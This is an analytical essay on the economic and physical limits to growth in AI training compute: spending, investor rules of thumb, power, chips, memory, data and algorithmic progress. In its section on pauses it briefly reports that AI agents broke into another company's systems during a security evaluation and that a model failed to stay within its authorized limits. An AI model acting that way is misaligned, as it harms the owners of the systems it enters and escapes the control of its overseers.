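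Past projects suggest that 1% is affordable. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) notes that the Manhattan Project cost nearly 1% of one year's US output, spread over three years, and that NASA's budget peaked at about 0.5% during the Apollo program. The four companies' plans are already more than four times NASA's peak as a share of US output, and private investors are paying for them. The world invests about 27% of its output, so spending 10% on AI would take more than a third of the money that now goes into investment of every kind, including houses, roads, factories and power stations. Spending 3% would take about a ninth, which seems possible if the returns are obvious, but probably not otherwise.

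### One training system and the total

The limit on total spending differs from the limit on what one developer can train with. Nesov estimates that the hardware for the largest training run cost about 2% of the four companies' capital expenditure in 2024 and 3–4% in 2026. Most of the rest went to hardware for serving customers, for research, and for other developers.

Because the largest system takes such a small share of total spending, it can keep growing for a while after the total levels off. If total spending stopped at $1.4 trillion a year, the $140 billion system that Nesov projects for 2028 would take 10% of one year's spending, and its owner could spread the cost over two or three years. The $770 billion system would take over half. But no single company controls the total, and even the $140 billion system equals almost two-thirds of everything that Amazon, the biggest spender,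 plans to invest in 2026.

A third quantity, the amortized cost of a training run, is much smaller than the other two. Martens puts it at nearly $200 million for the top models of late 2024, but whoever buys the hardware has to pay for the whole system up front. Arguments about what is affordable often go wrong because they compare one kind of cost with a limit on another kind.

### What investors will pay for

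Whether lenders and shareholders provide the next trillion depends on what they expect to earn. In the 2025 Epoch AI conversation, Edelman argued that they don't know even the order of magnitude of spending that AI justifies. It might be billions or tens of trillions, and an investor who overshoots by a factor of a hundred loses an enormous sum. She thinks they therefore look at present results, assume growth will continue for another year or two, invest on that basis, and then look again. She sees the British railways and the internet boom as precedents, in which investors faced similar uncertainty and scaled up quickly.

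Edelman's rule of thumb is that yearly investment can reach about ten times AI's current revenue. Under this rule, investors will put in $100 billion when revenue is $10 billion, and $1 trillion when it is $100 billion. She called the numbers very approximate and said that impressive results can sometimes attract investment in place of revenue. She said the rule matches events better than the investment part of Epoch AI's own economic model, in which investors weigh all the possible outcomes and are willing to spend far more.

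OpenAI's revenue gives the longest series for a test.

| Year | Capital expenditure of the four companies | OpenAI's annualized revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 billion | $6 billion | 42 |
| 2025 | $410 billion | over $20 billion | about 20 |
| 2026 | $730 billion (planned) | near $70 billion (unnamed sources) | about 10 |

The ratio has halved each year because revenue has grown faster than investment. 2026 appears to fit the rule exactly only if OpenAI's revenue is counted alone. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion brings revenue to $135 billion and lowers the ratio to 5.4, or to about 7 if OpenAI's actual revenue is nearer $40 billion. Including AI products from Google, Microsoft and others would lower it further.

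By Edelman's rule, investors should be willing to put in between $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion a year, and companies are spending well short of that. The gap could mean that the rule's multiple of ten is too high, but Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that something other than investors' caution is holding companies back. On this evidence, revenue didn't limit spending in 2026, and the figures leave room for the spending that Bank of America expects in 2027.

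The rule can't hold for long if revenue keeps growing this fast. Sevilla and Edelman thought that AI companies could plausibly double their revenue every year until 2030. Starting from $135 billion, that would give $2.2 trillion, and investment of ten times that would be about 15% of world output. Investors accept a multiple of ten only because they expect revenue to grow several times over. Once growth slows, the multiple has to come down, so investment can fall while revenue is still rising. For instance, if revenue grew from $200 billion to $300 billion while the multiple dropped from five to three, investment would fall from $1 trillion to $900 billion. Such a fall would slow compute growth more abruptly than the flat budgets in Nesov's calculation.

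### Can the returns justify it?

Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued in 2024 that productivity would grow too slowly to pay for the trend. He extrapolated the cost of training one model to $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. Infrastructure costs about ten times as much as training, and he assumed that at least five companies would each build their own, so he projected total investment of $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035. He gives the 2030 figure as 7% of world output, but by his own numbers it is 7% of all investment and 1.7% of output, which makes it look much more affordable than he concluded. The 2035 figure is still more than the world produces in a year.

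Martens also estimated how large an economy would have to be to repay a trillion dollars of AI investment. If the investment raised productivity by 3% in the 90% of the economy outside the digital sector, total output would rise by 2.7%. An economy of $37 trillion would then gain $1 trillion, enough to repay the investment if AI companies captured the entire gain. If they captured half, the economy would have to be about twice as large, close to the $75 trillion combined size of all the advanced economies. He therefore considered $1 trillion a credible choke point.

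That calculation compares the investment with a single year's gain. Higher productivity usually lasts, so five years of the same gain would return five times as much. But AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and companies competing for the lead have to keep buying new ones. The break-even point depends mainly on which of these effects is larger, and on whether competition forces AI companies to pass most of the gain on to customers. Investment now exceeds $700 billion a year, so we will soon see whether he is right about the choke point.

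Martens expected some of the spending to go beyond what returns could justify. Companies fear missing a great opportunity, governments see a military race between the United States and China, and in 2024 investors marked down the shares of any company that seemed to hesitate. The pressure from investors may be changing. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after it reported its larger cash deficit in October 2026. It had also missed forecasts for revenue and profit, so the fall can't be attributed to spending alone, but investors now worry about overspending as well as falling behind.

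### A theory of profitable training

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how fast a profit-maximizing company should increase its spending on training large language models (LLMs). Their hypothetical company chooses how large a model to build, how much data to train it on, and how much of its output to sell. The company can charge more for a better model but must spend more to train it, and a larger model also costs more to run. They assume that model size and data have to grow together, that data are free, and that the company has no competitors.

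How much more money can be invested depends mostly on how much more customers will pay for higher quality. Hao and Merrill describe this with a number, γ. At γ = −1, customers value each further unit of quality as much as the last. At γ = 0, which they take as a reasonable default, each doubling of quality adds a fixed amount to the price, so each further unit is worth less than the last. They calculate upper bounds on profitable growth using Epoch AI's estimates that hardware delivers 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year and that algorithms improve threefold each year.

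| Case | Upper bound on yearly growth in training cost |
|---|---|
| γ = −1 | 7.6-fold |
| γ = 0 | 4.1-fold |
| γ = −1, hardware stops improving | 4.7-fold |
| γ = 0, hardware stops improving | 3-fold |

Hao and Merrill compare these bounds with fivefold annual growth and conclude that companies are expanding too fast unless γ is about −0.77 or lower, which means that customers' appetite for quality hardly declines. If hardware stopped improving, even the most permissive case wouldn't justify fivefold growth. If companies have run out of training data, cheaper hardware should lower spending on training, since there would be no reason to build a bigger model.

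But the fivefold figure is growth in operations, while the bounds are in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that cost grows more slowly, by 3.5-fold a year, and Cottier and colleagues estimate 2.4-fold. Both rates are below the 4.1-fold bound, so in the default case, with compute as the constraint, a comparison in dollars no longer shows that companies spend too much.

It doesn't show that they spend the right amount, because an upper bound can be far above the best choice, and Hao and Merrill expect that someone could tighten theirs. The 4.1-fold bound, which is for γ = 0, looks especially loose. Their formula for other values of γ gives only 1.37-fold growth as γ approaches zero, and such a small change in customers' tastes shouldn't cut the profitable rate by two-thirds. By that formula, growth of 3.5-fold a year is within bounds only if γ is about −0.6 or lower. Present growth can then be profitable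 only if customers keep paying substantially more for better models, which is much the same condition Hao and Merrill reached.

The economic model leaves out some of the strongest reasons to spend. A company with rivals may have to train a better AI model just to keep its customers, even if the industry loses money as a result. The theory also excludes AI that speeds up its own improvement and customers who value each gain in quality more than the last. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy believes in at least one of these, so the theory can't settle that person's disagreement with a sceptic. It does show how optimistic a company has to be about demand before rapid growth in its training budget makes sense.

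### Earlier predictions of a ceiling

People have been predicting since 2018 that money would soon run out. OpenAI had just reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Carey calculated how long anyone could afford that growth. Hardware was getting cheaper by a factor of ten only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would have to grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years to keep up the trend. He started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself to play Go.

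He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and found that the trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend up to 1% of national output, which was $200 billion at the time, and the trend would reach that in 5 to 6 years. Specialized chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper could add another 3 to 4 years. He concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years and might well end sooner. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, updated his argument and estimated that companies could sustain the trend for about two and a half more years.

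In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended much the same trend from a later start. If the price of compute stayed constant, the largest model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. They expected the trend to break within two to three years and thought it might already have broken.

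Training compute was below the trend by 2020, when GPT-3 came out. The trend implied a model of about 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, and GPT-3 took about 3,600. (A petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) By the end of 2021 the trend implied a million petaFLOPS-days, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Gemini Ultra took when it was announced two years later. Carey's private limit corresponds to a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2022, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, three years later.

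Both predictions were literally correct, since tenfold growth did not last. But it ended before companies hit the ceiling, when the largest runs cost a tiny fraction of $20 billion. Compute then kept growing at a lower rate that companies could afford for much longer. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* reports that compute had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. This fourfold annual growth was far faster than the earlier pace of one doubling every 20 months. A reader who took Carey or Lohn and Musser to mean that compute would soon grow only as fast as chips improved would have been wrong by at least several years.

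The limits on spending have also risen. In 2018 Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, and in 2026 Amazon plans to invest eleven times that in its facilities. A commenter on the 2019 post had objected that manufacturers would build more factories if buyers were willing to pay for huge numbers of processors, which is roughly what happened once there were AI products to sell.

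Carey's method still works with better inputs. Carey got dates in the early 2020s by assuming too high a growth rate. If a run cost $200 million in late 2024, as Martens estimates, and the cost grows 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, it reaches $20 billion between 2028 and early 2030 and $200 billion between 2030 and 2032.

So the record is evidence mostly against precise dates, but also against the idea that growth continues at full speed until it stops abruptly. If spending growth slowed to 1.3-fold a year, the total wouldn't reach 3% of world output until about 2034. Compute would keep growing by perhaps 1.8-fold a year in the meantime, and a forecaster who spreads probability over orders of magnitude would have to move some of that probability from this decade to the next.

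There is less room for the same mistake now, however. In 2018 the largest experiment could grow 2,000-fold before it reached Carey's limit for companies. Total spending in 2026 can grow only about fivefold before it reaches 3% of world output. If spending doubles every year, even a tenfold error in that ceiling would change the date it is reached by only about three and a half years. Spending could hardly keep doubling beyond about the end of 2032, when it would equal everything the world now invests, unless AI had by then made the economy grow much faster.

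## Power, chips, data and construction time

The supply of electricity, chips and data limits how large an AI training run can be, even for a company with unlimited money. To estimate the largest run feasible in a given year, researchers project the supply of each input, work out how much of it one developer could get, and convert that amount to FLOP. The lowest of the resulting figures is their estimate.

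The most detailed estimate of this kind is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a training run would last two to nine months, and that one company could obtain 10–40% of the available power or chips.

| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
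| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, and about what training compute would reach if it grew fourfold a year from 2024. Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips.

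This result depends heavily on how much of the supply goes into a single run. Epoch AI's central assumption was 26%, because it expected the best-equipped company to have about a third of the total and to use 80% of that for training. A year later, *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, estimated that the largest runs used only about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity. If that share did not rise, the same supply would allow a run of only about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The larger figure therefore requires one developer to concentrate its hardware on one model more than any developer had attempted by 2025.

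### Power

Epoch AI worked out the power requirement from a run whose hardware is public. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100 chips, each of which needs about 1,700 watts once servers and cooling are included, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. These savings multiply to 24:

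*27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW*

All the data centers in the United States were using about 20 GW in 2024.

To estimate the supply, Epoch AI started with the total capacity of US data centers, about 40 GW, and assumed it would grow 15% a year, reaching about 90 GW by 2030. It expected ordinary internet and cloud services to need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. One training run could use 26% of that, or 8 GW, which is slightly more than it needs. The range in the table is wide partly because the estimate subtracts one large number from another. If total capacity grew by 20% a year instead of 15%, the amount left for AI would nearly double.

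Developers could also pay for new power stations. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants would have added about 20% to the cost of the chips in 2024, and would add about 40% by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more energy-efficient. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a transmission line takes about ten, and in 2024 new plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid. Epoch AI therefore assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

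*AI in 2030* projects a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, half the earlier figure, using about 10 GW of power. That is more than three times as much power per unit of compute as in the earlier projection. Dropping the assumption that runs will last three times as long would produce about this difference, and by 2025 Epoch AI thought that run lengths might level off. Epoch AI reached a similar power figure by extrapolating from AI supercomputers, the largest of which would need 9 GW in 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 4–16 GW for the largest runs on current trends, and concludes that the United States is building enough power infrastructure for runs of about 10 GW.

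The largest sites are growing fast enough to make these numbers plausible. In September 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest, at about 946 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site would reach 5 GW, the top of the 2024 range for one campus, in the autumn of 2028. A 10 GW training run would probably still need several sites. Power figures are not always comparable, because a site's total includes cooling and other overheads as well as the computing equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains.

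Growth will be uneven, however. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion to then bring the largest site's capacity back to its trend of 3.3-fold growth a year. Anyone who looked only at early 2027 could mistake this pause for the start of the long slowdown.

The grid queue has not stopped companies from building the largest sites, which go from empty land to operation in less than two years. The queue delays new power plants that feed the grid, so a data center can avoid it by using spare capacity or generating its own electricity. Once spare capacity runs out, slow connections are more likely to limit the total power available to AI than to limit the size of the largest site.

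### Chips and memory

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million by 2030. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship only 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and packaging, as in 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processors, would have needed only about 5% of its capacity for that generation of chips to make two million H100s. It was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to add 60% a year through 2026, while one analyst firm expected memory production to grow by 45% a year. From these plans, Epoch AI projected that AI chip production would grow by 30–100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. In its median projection, one developer could train on 100 million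 H100-equivalents by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Supply has so far kept up with that projection. Multiplying the two growth rates implies that the computing power of chips sold should grow between 1.9- and 2.9-fold a year, and it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of them that year, since the world's stock roughly tripled. The total will pass 100 million in 2027 if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, or in 2028 if growth drops to 1.5-fold, still well before the end of the decade.

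A memory shortage could change this calculation. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix was the leading maker of high-bandwidth memory in 2024. In the first half of 2026, he predicted that the shortage would last until 2030, with capacity doubling in five years, or growing by only about 15% a year. Manufacturers can increase high-bandwidth memory output faster than that by converting production lines for ordinary memory, as they did in 2024, but only until they have converted most of them. If AI chips took 20% of all memory output, and their production grew by 70% a year while total memory output grew by 15%, they would need all of it in about four years. The 20% is a hypothetical figure, and SK Group benefits if its customers expect a long shortage. Still, of all the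 inputs, memory has the largest gap between how fast suppliers expect to expand and how fast AI developers want to grow.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats chips as less of a constraint. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, but the report concludes that production could support a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, while current growth would require a run only 10,000 times the size. The report uses Epoch AI's 2024 range for the share of chips one company can own, 10–40% of the total, so its conclusion is not an independent check.

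Developers also need chips to serve their customers. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that a company would use 80% of its chips for one training run. That fits poorly with its later finding that 60–80% of compute had been going to inference, which means running finished models. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that inference will crowd out training, because a better-trained model needs less computation to do the same job. In its example, a developer that uses 100 units of compute for inference and 1 for training could get equally good results with 10 of each. This gives developers a reason to keep the two roughly in balance, but that would still leave far less than 80% for one training run.

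### Training data

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and Epoch AI assumed 20 tokens for each parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of compute. A developer with more data can then train a proportionally larger model, so the largest worthwhile run grows with the square of the data:

*training compute = 0.3 × tokens²*

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. Training on all of it once would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expects the web to grow by half by 2030, to about 750 trillion tokens, slightly less than the roughly 820 trillion needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

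Images and video could make up the difference. The internet has perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI guessed that each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, which adds over 400 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on the same data several times, although they discard much of it as poor quality. These uncertainties give a fifty-fold range for the supply of data. Because the compute a training run can use grows with the square of its data, the range for the largest possible run is several thousand-fold, by far the widest of any constraint in the study.

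Text now looks scarcer than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that developers might exhaust public text before 2027, partly because they often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only high-quality text and puts it at about 10 trillion tokens. By the formula above, one pass over that text would support only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and xAI used roughly 15 times that much compute for Grok 3. Developers must therefore already be reusing text, accepting lower quality, or finding other data.

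Another source is synthetic data, which AI models produce. In 2024, Epoch AI roughly calculated how much compute this would take. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one, and the current model can produce good enough data by reasoning step by step, which takes about ten times as much compute per token. Generating the dataset would then take about as much compute as training on it. This would double the total compute needed and delay training by about six months if compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI considered synthetic data too speculative to include in its estimate.

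By 2025 Epoch AI considered synthetic data the main reason that a shortage of text would not stop growth. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at problems, so a small set of problems can yield a large amount of training data. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on problems amounting to tens of millions of tokens of human-written data, and that the model generated trillions more tokens while solving them.

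The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In fields such as creative writing or strategic planning, errors can build up when models learn from each other's output. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov saw signs that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, and he expected natural text to run out around 2029. If he is right, developers can keep using compute after that but will gain less from it. Since he wrote, the coding tasks that AI can complete have rapidly grown longer, which is some evidence against his view, though coding is one of the fields where answers are easy to check.

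### Moving data between chips

Training speed also has a limit that more hardware can't remove. Developers train a model in batches, and after each batch the chips must combine their results to update the parameters before they can start the next. Each exchange takes time, which limits how many batches fit in a run of a few months.

Epoch AI's example of widely separated sites shows how distant this limit is. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber, and each adjustment to the model needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could make about 240 million adjustments. If each adjustment uses a batch of 60 million tokens, which may be the size OpenAI used for GPT-4, the model could learn from about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

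The amount of data to exchange limits the size of a training run more than the delay does. If each site had a single 2024 network switch, exchanging the adjustments for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, and the largest run would be only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can install many switches side by side, and Epoch AI expected them to have enough by 2030 for a run of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The extra fiber and switches are cheap compared with the chips.

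Similar delays arise inside a data center because a model's layers do their calculations in order. Epoch AI put the resulting limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) puts it at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but finds that moving data starts to hold back growth beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger batches might solve the problem, if models still learn well from them. A developer who reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and kept increasing compute fourfold a year would reach the lower end of Epoch AI's range in 2032.

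### What happens when supply becomes the limit

By Epoch AI's projections, a shortage of power or chips would slow growth in compute but not end it. The power available to AI would grow by 47% a year and chips would become 28% more energy-efficient each year, which together would allow compute to grow 1.9-fold a year. Chip production would allow growth of 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. A developer that already had the largest share of total compute it could get could therefore still increase its training compute about two- to threefold a year.

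This slowdown is milder than the one in the earlier worked example, where growth dropped from fivefold to 1.4-fold. Fivefold growth covers 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, 2.5-fold covers 0.4, and 1.4-fold covers 0.15. If a year's share of the probability depended only on compute, supply limits alone would cut it by a little under half. The steeper drop requires budgets to level off as well.

There is fairly good evidence that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be possible in 2030, but feasibility studies don't show whether budgets will keep growing enough to fund it. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not assess whether anyone would pay for it. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, calls investment a key uncertainty and finds that spending plans are consistent with current growth only until 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also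 treats continued investment as an open question.

The two questions are also connected, because supply in 2030 depends on what companies order now. Epoch AI thought the United States could add 100 GW of power if suppliers had three to five years to plan, and new chip factories take about as long. Companies that want the extra power or new factories by 2030 must commit by about 2027, before they see how much revenue the next generation of models can bring in.

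### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman thinks this need to commit early will slow growth. In a 2025 newsletter article for Epoch AI, she and her colleagues start from her view that investors expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the results before going further. They have to wait longer for the results of larger steps.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
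| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion, a 10,000-fold increase. This is the basis for Edelman's estimate that each tenfold increase adds about one year.

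The article applies this to OpenAI, which in 2025 had about $15 billion worth of computing hardware, a total that was growing 2.2-fold a year. Reaching $1 trillion takes a 67-fold increase, and at a constant rate the wait is

*ln 67 / ln 2.2 = 5.3 years*

which leads to late 2030. With longer lead times, the article puts the date at around 2035. It gives no formula, and the result depends on how the delays add up.

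| Assumption about delays | Date of the trillion-dollar stock |
|---|---|
| No added delay | Late 2030 |
| Each tenfold increase adds one year | 2032 |
| The first adds one year, the next adds two | 2033 |
| Investors wait out a full lead time at each step, first two years and then three | 2035 |

A 67-fold increase is 1.8 orders of magnitude. Adding one year for each order of magnitude therefore delays the date by less than two years. Only the last assumption reproduces the published date of 2035, so that forecast requires investors to wait for results at every step before ordering more. If they place new orders while earlier ones are still under construction, the delay is much shorter. According to the paper, lead times might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase.

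Training runs could keep growing fast after growth in the total stock of chips slows, because a developer can use more of its chips for one run. The article estimates that this could sustain fivefold growth for one to two more years. Other figures from Epoch AI support this. If the largest runs used 2.5% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and OpenAI had 10–15% of it, a run used between a sixth and a quarter of a leading developer's chips. Raising that share to 80% would multiply training compute by three to five. On the slower path to 2035, OpenAI's stock grows about 1.5-fold a year in dollars, or roughly twofold in computing speed as hardware gets cheaper. Runs that grow fivefold a year would then use up the spare chips in about a year and a half.

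So far, companies have built data centers faster than the article expected. It expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to be the largest site by January 2028. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt sites in two years or less. Spending has not slowed either. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

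These figures are evidence against the idea that investors wait for each result before investing more, at least while revenue is rising this quickly. They are weaker evidence about chip factories, which have the longest lead times in the table. If memory remains short until 2030, as Chey expects, the delay that Edelman predicted will have happened because companies started building factories too late.

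### Pauses by governments and developers

Governments can also restrict construction. A pause on approvals for new data centers, such as the one in Texas, mainly affects projects that have not started. Since a large site takes one to two years to build, most of the effect on computing capacity comes a year or more later. A short pause delays some openings by a few months. Companies can build in other states, and the two sites that Epoch AI expects to bring the record back to trend are in Iowa and Louisiana. A pause in a single state could therefore noticeably slow the growth of AI compute only if it lasted years or other states copied it.

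AI developers paused some of their training in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

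The August pauses delayed training by weeks. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay makes the largest run at any given date about 6% smaller. Companies also kept buying chips. The jump in Broadcom's shipments and Anthropic's large compute bill both date from the third quarter of 2026. A developer that resumes training with more hardware can make up much of the lost time.

An open-ended pause could matter more. Six months without training would leave the largest run less than half the size it would otherwise have been, though the developer could catch up later if it kept adding hardware. The lasting damage would come from lost revenue, because a company that can't release its new models has less to sell and its investors have less reason to fund the next data center. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay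 reliably within its authorized limits in internal tests.

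## Whether better algorithms can replace growth in compute

When money or chips run short, developers can get better models out of the compute they have by improving their algorithms. In the worked probability example, a compute slowdown lowers the annual chance for only a few years if algorithmic progress holds steady, but for more than twenty years if algorithmic progress slows too. How strongly a forecast should favour this decade therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much compute it takes to improve them.

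### Estimates from 1.6-fold to 60-fold

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. In 2025, Ho and a different group measured progress on an index that combines many tests and got sixfold. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives only 1.6-fold a year for better methods alone, with model size and data held constant.

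The highest estimate is Aaron Scher's, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of test score, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, which outliers affect more, was 60-fold.

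I calculated the last column of the table myself. It shows what share of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, would remain if growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year while algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Growth that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Better methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 39% |
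| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score on an index of many tests | 6× | 63% |
| Scher, median | Least compute used so far to reach a given score | 16× | 71% |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 60× | 78% |

So a compute slowdown could remove about a fifth to three-fifths of the growth, not counting any slowdown in algorithmic progress.

All these estimates have wide margins of error. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho reviews them, including his own, and gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Developers disclose the compute of so few models that a single pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute, which taken literally implies progress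 of more than 200-million-fold a year. Ho's 2024 estimate also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of that estimate.

Several well-known estimates cluster around three- to fourfold, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions whether this is real agreement. One is Epoch AI's estimate for pre-training, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The price of using a model and the compute needed to train it can change quite differently.

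Scher's estimate also differs slightly from what matters here, because it measures how much compute a developer needs to match a score that someone has already reached. One way to do this is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. In an early case, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the training compute. But the larger model has to exist first, so this kind of saving does little for a company trying to build the most capable model yet on a fixed amount of compute.

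### Progress that depends on scale

Ho doubts that a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency can come mainly from new algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient. The two models' designs are not different enough to explain that. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models.

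The rest may come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of over 20,000-fold from LSTMs to modern transformers, most of it from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. Their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude.

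If this is right, part of what researchers have counted as algorithmic progress came from growth in compute, which made old inventions more valuable each year. That part would fade when compute growth slowed, even if researchers kept working at full speed. Gains from better data may not depend on compute growth in this way. Ho notes that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks data explains this better than scale does.

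### A model in which research runs on compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, ties AI progress most closely to compute. It forecasts the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need.

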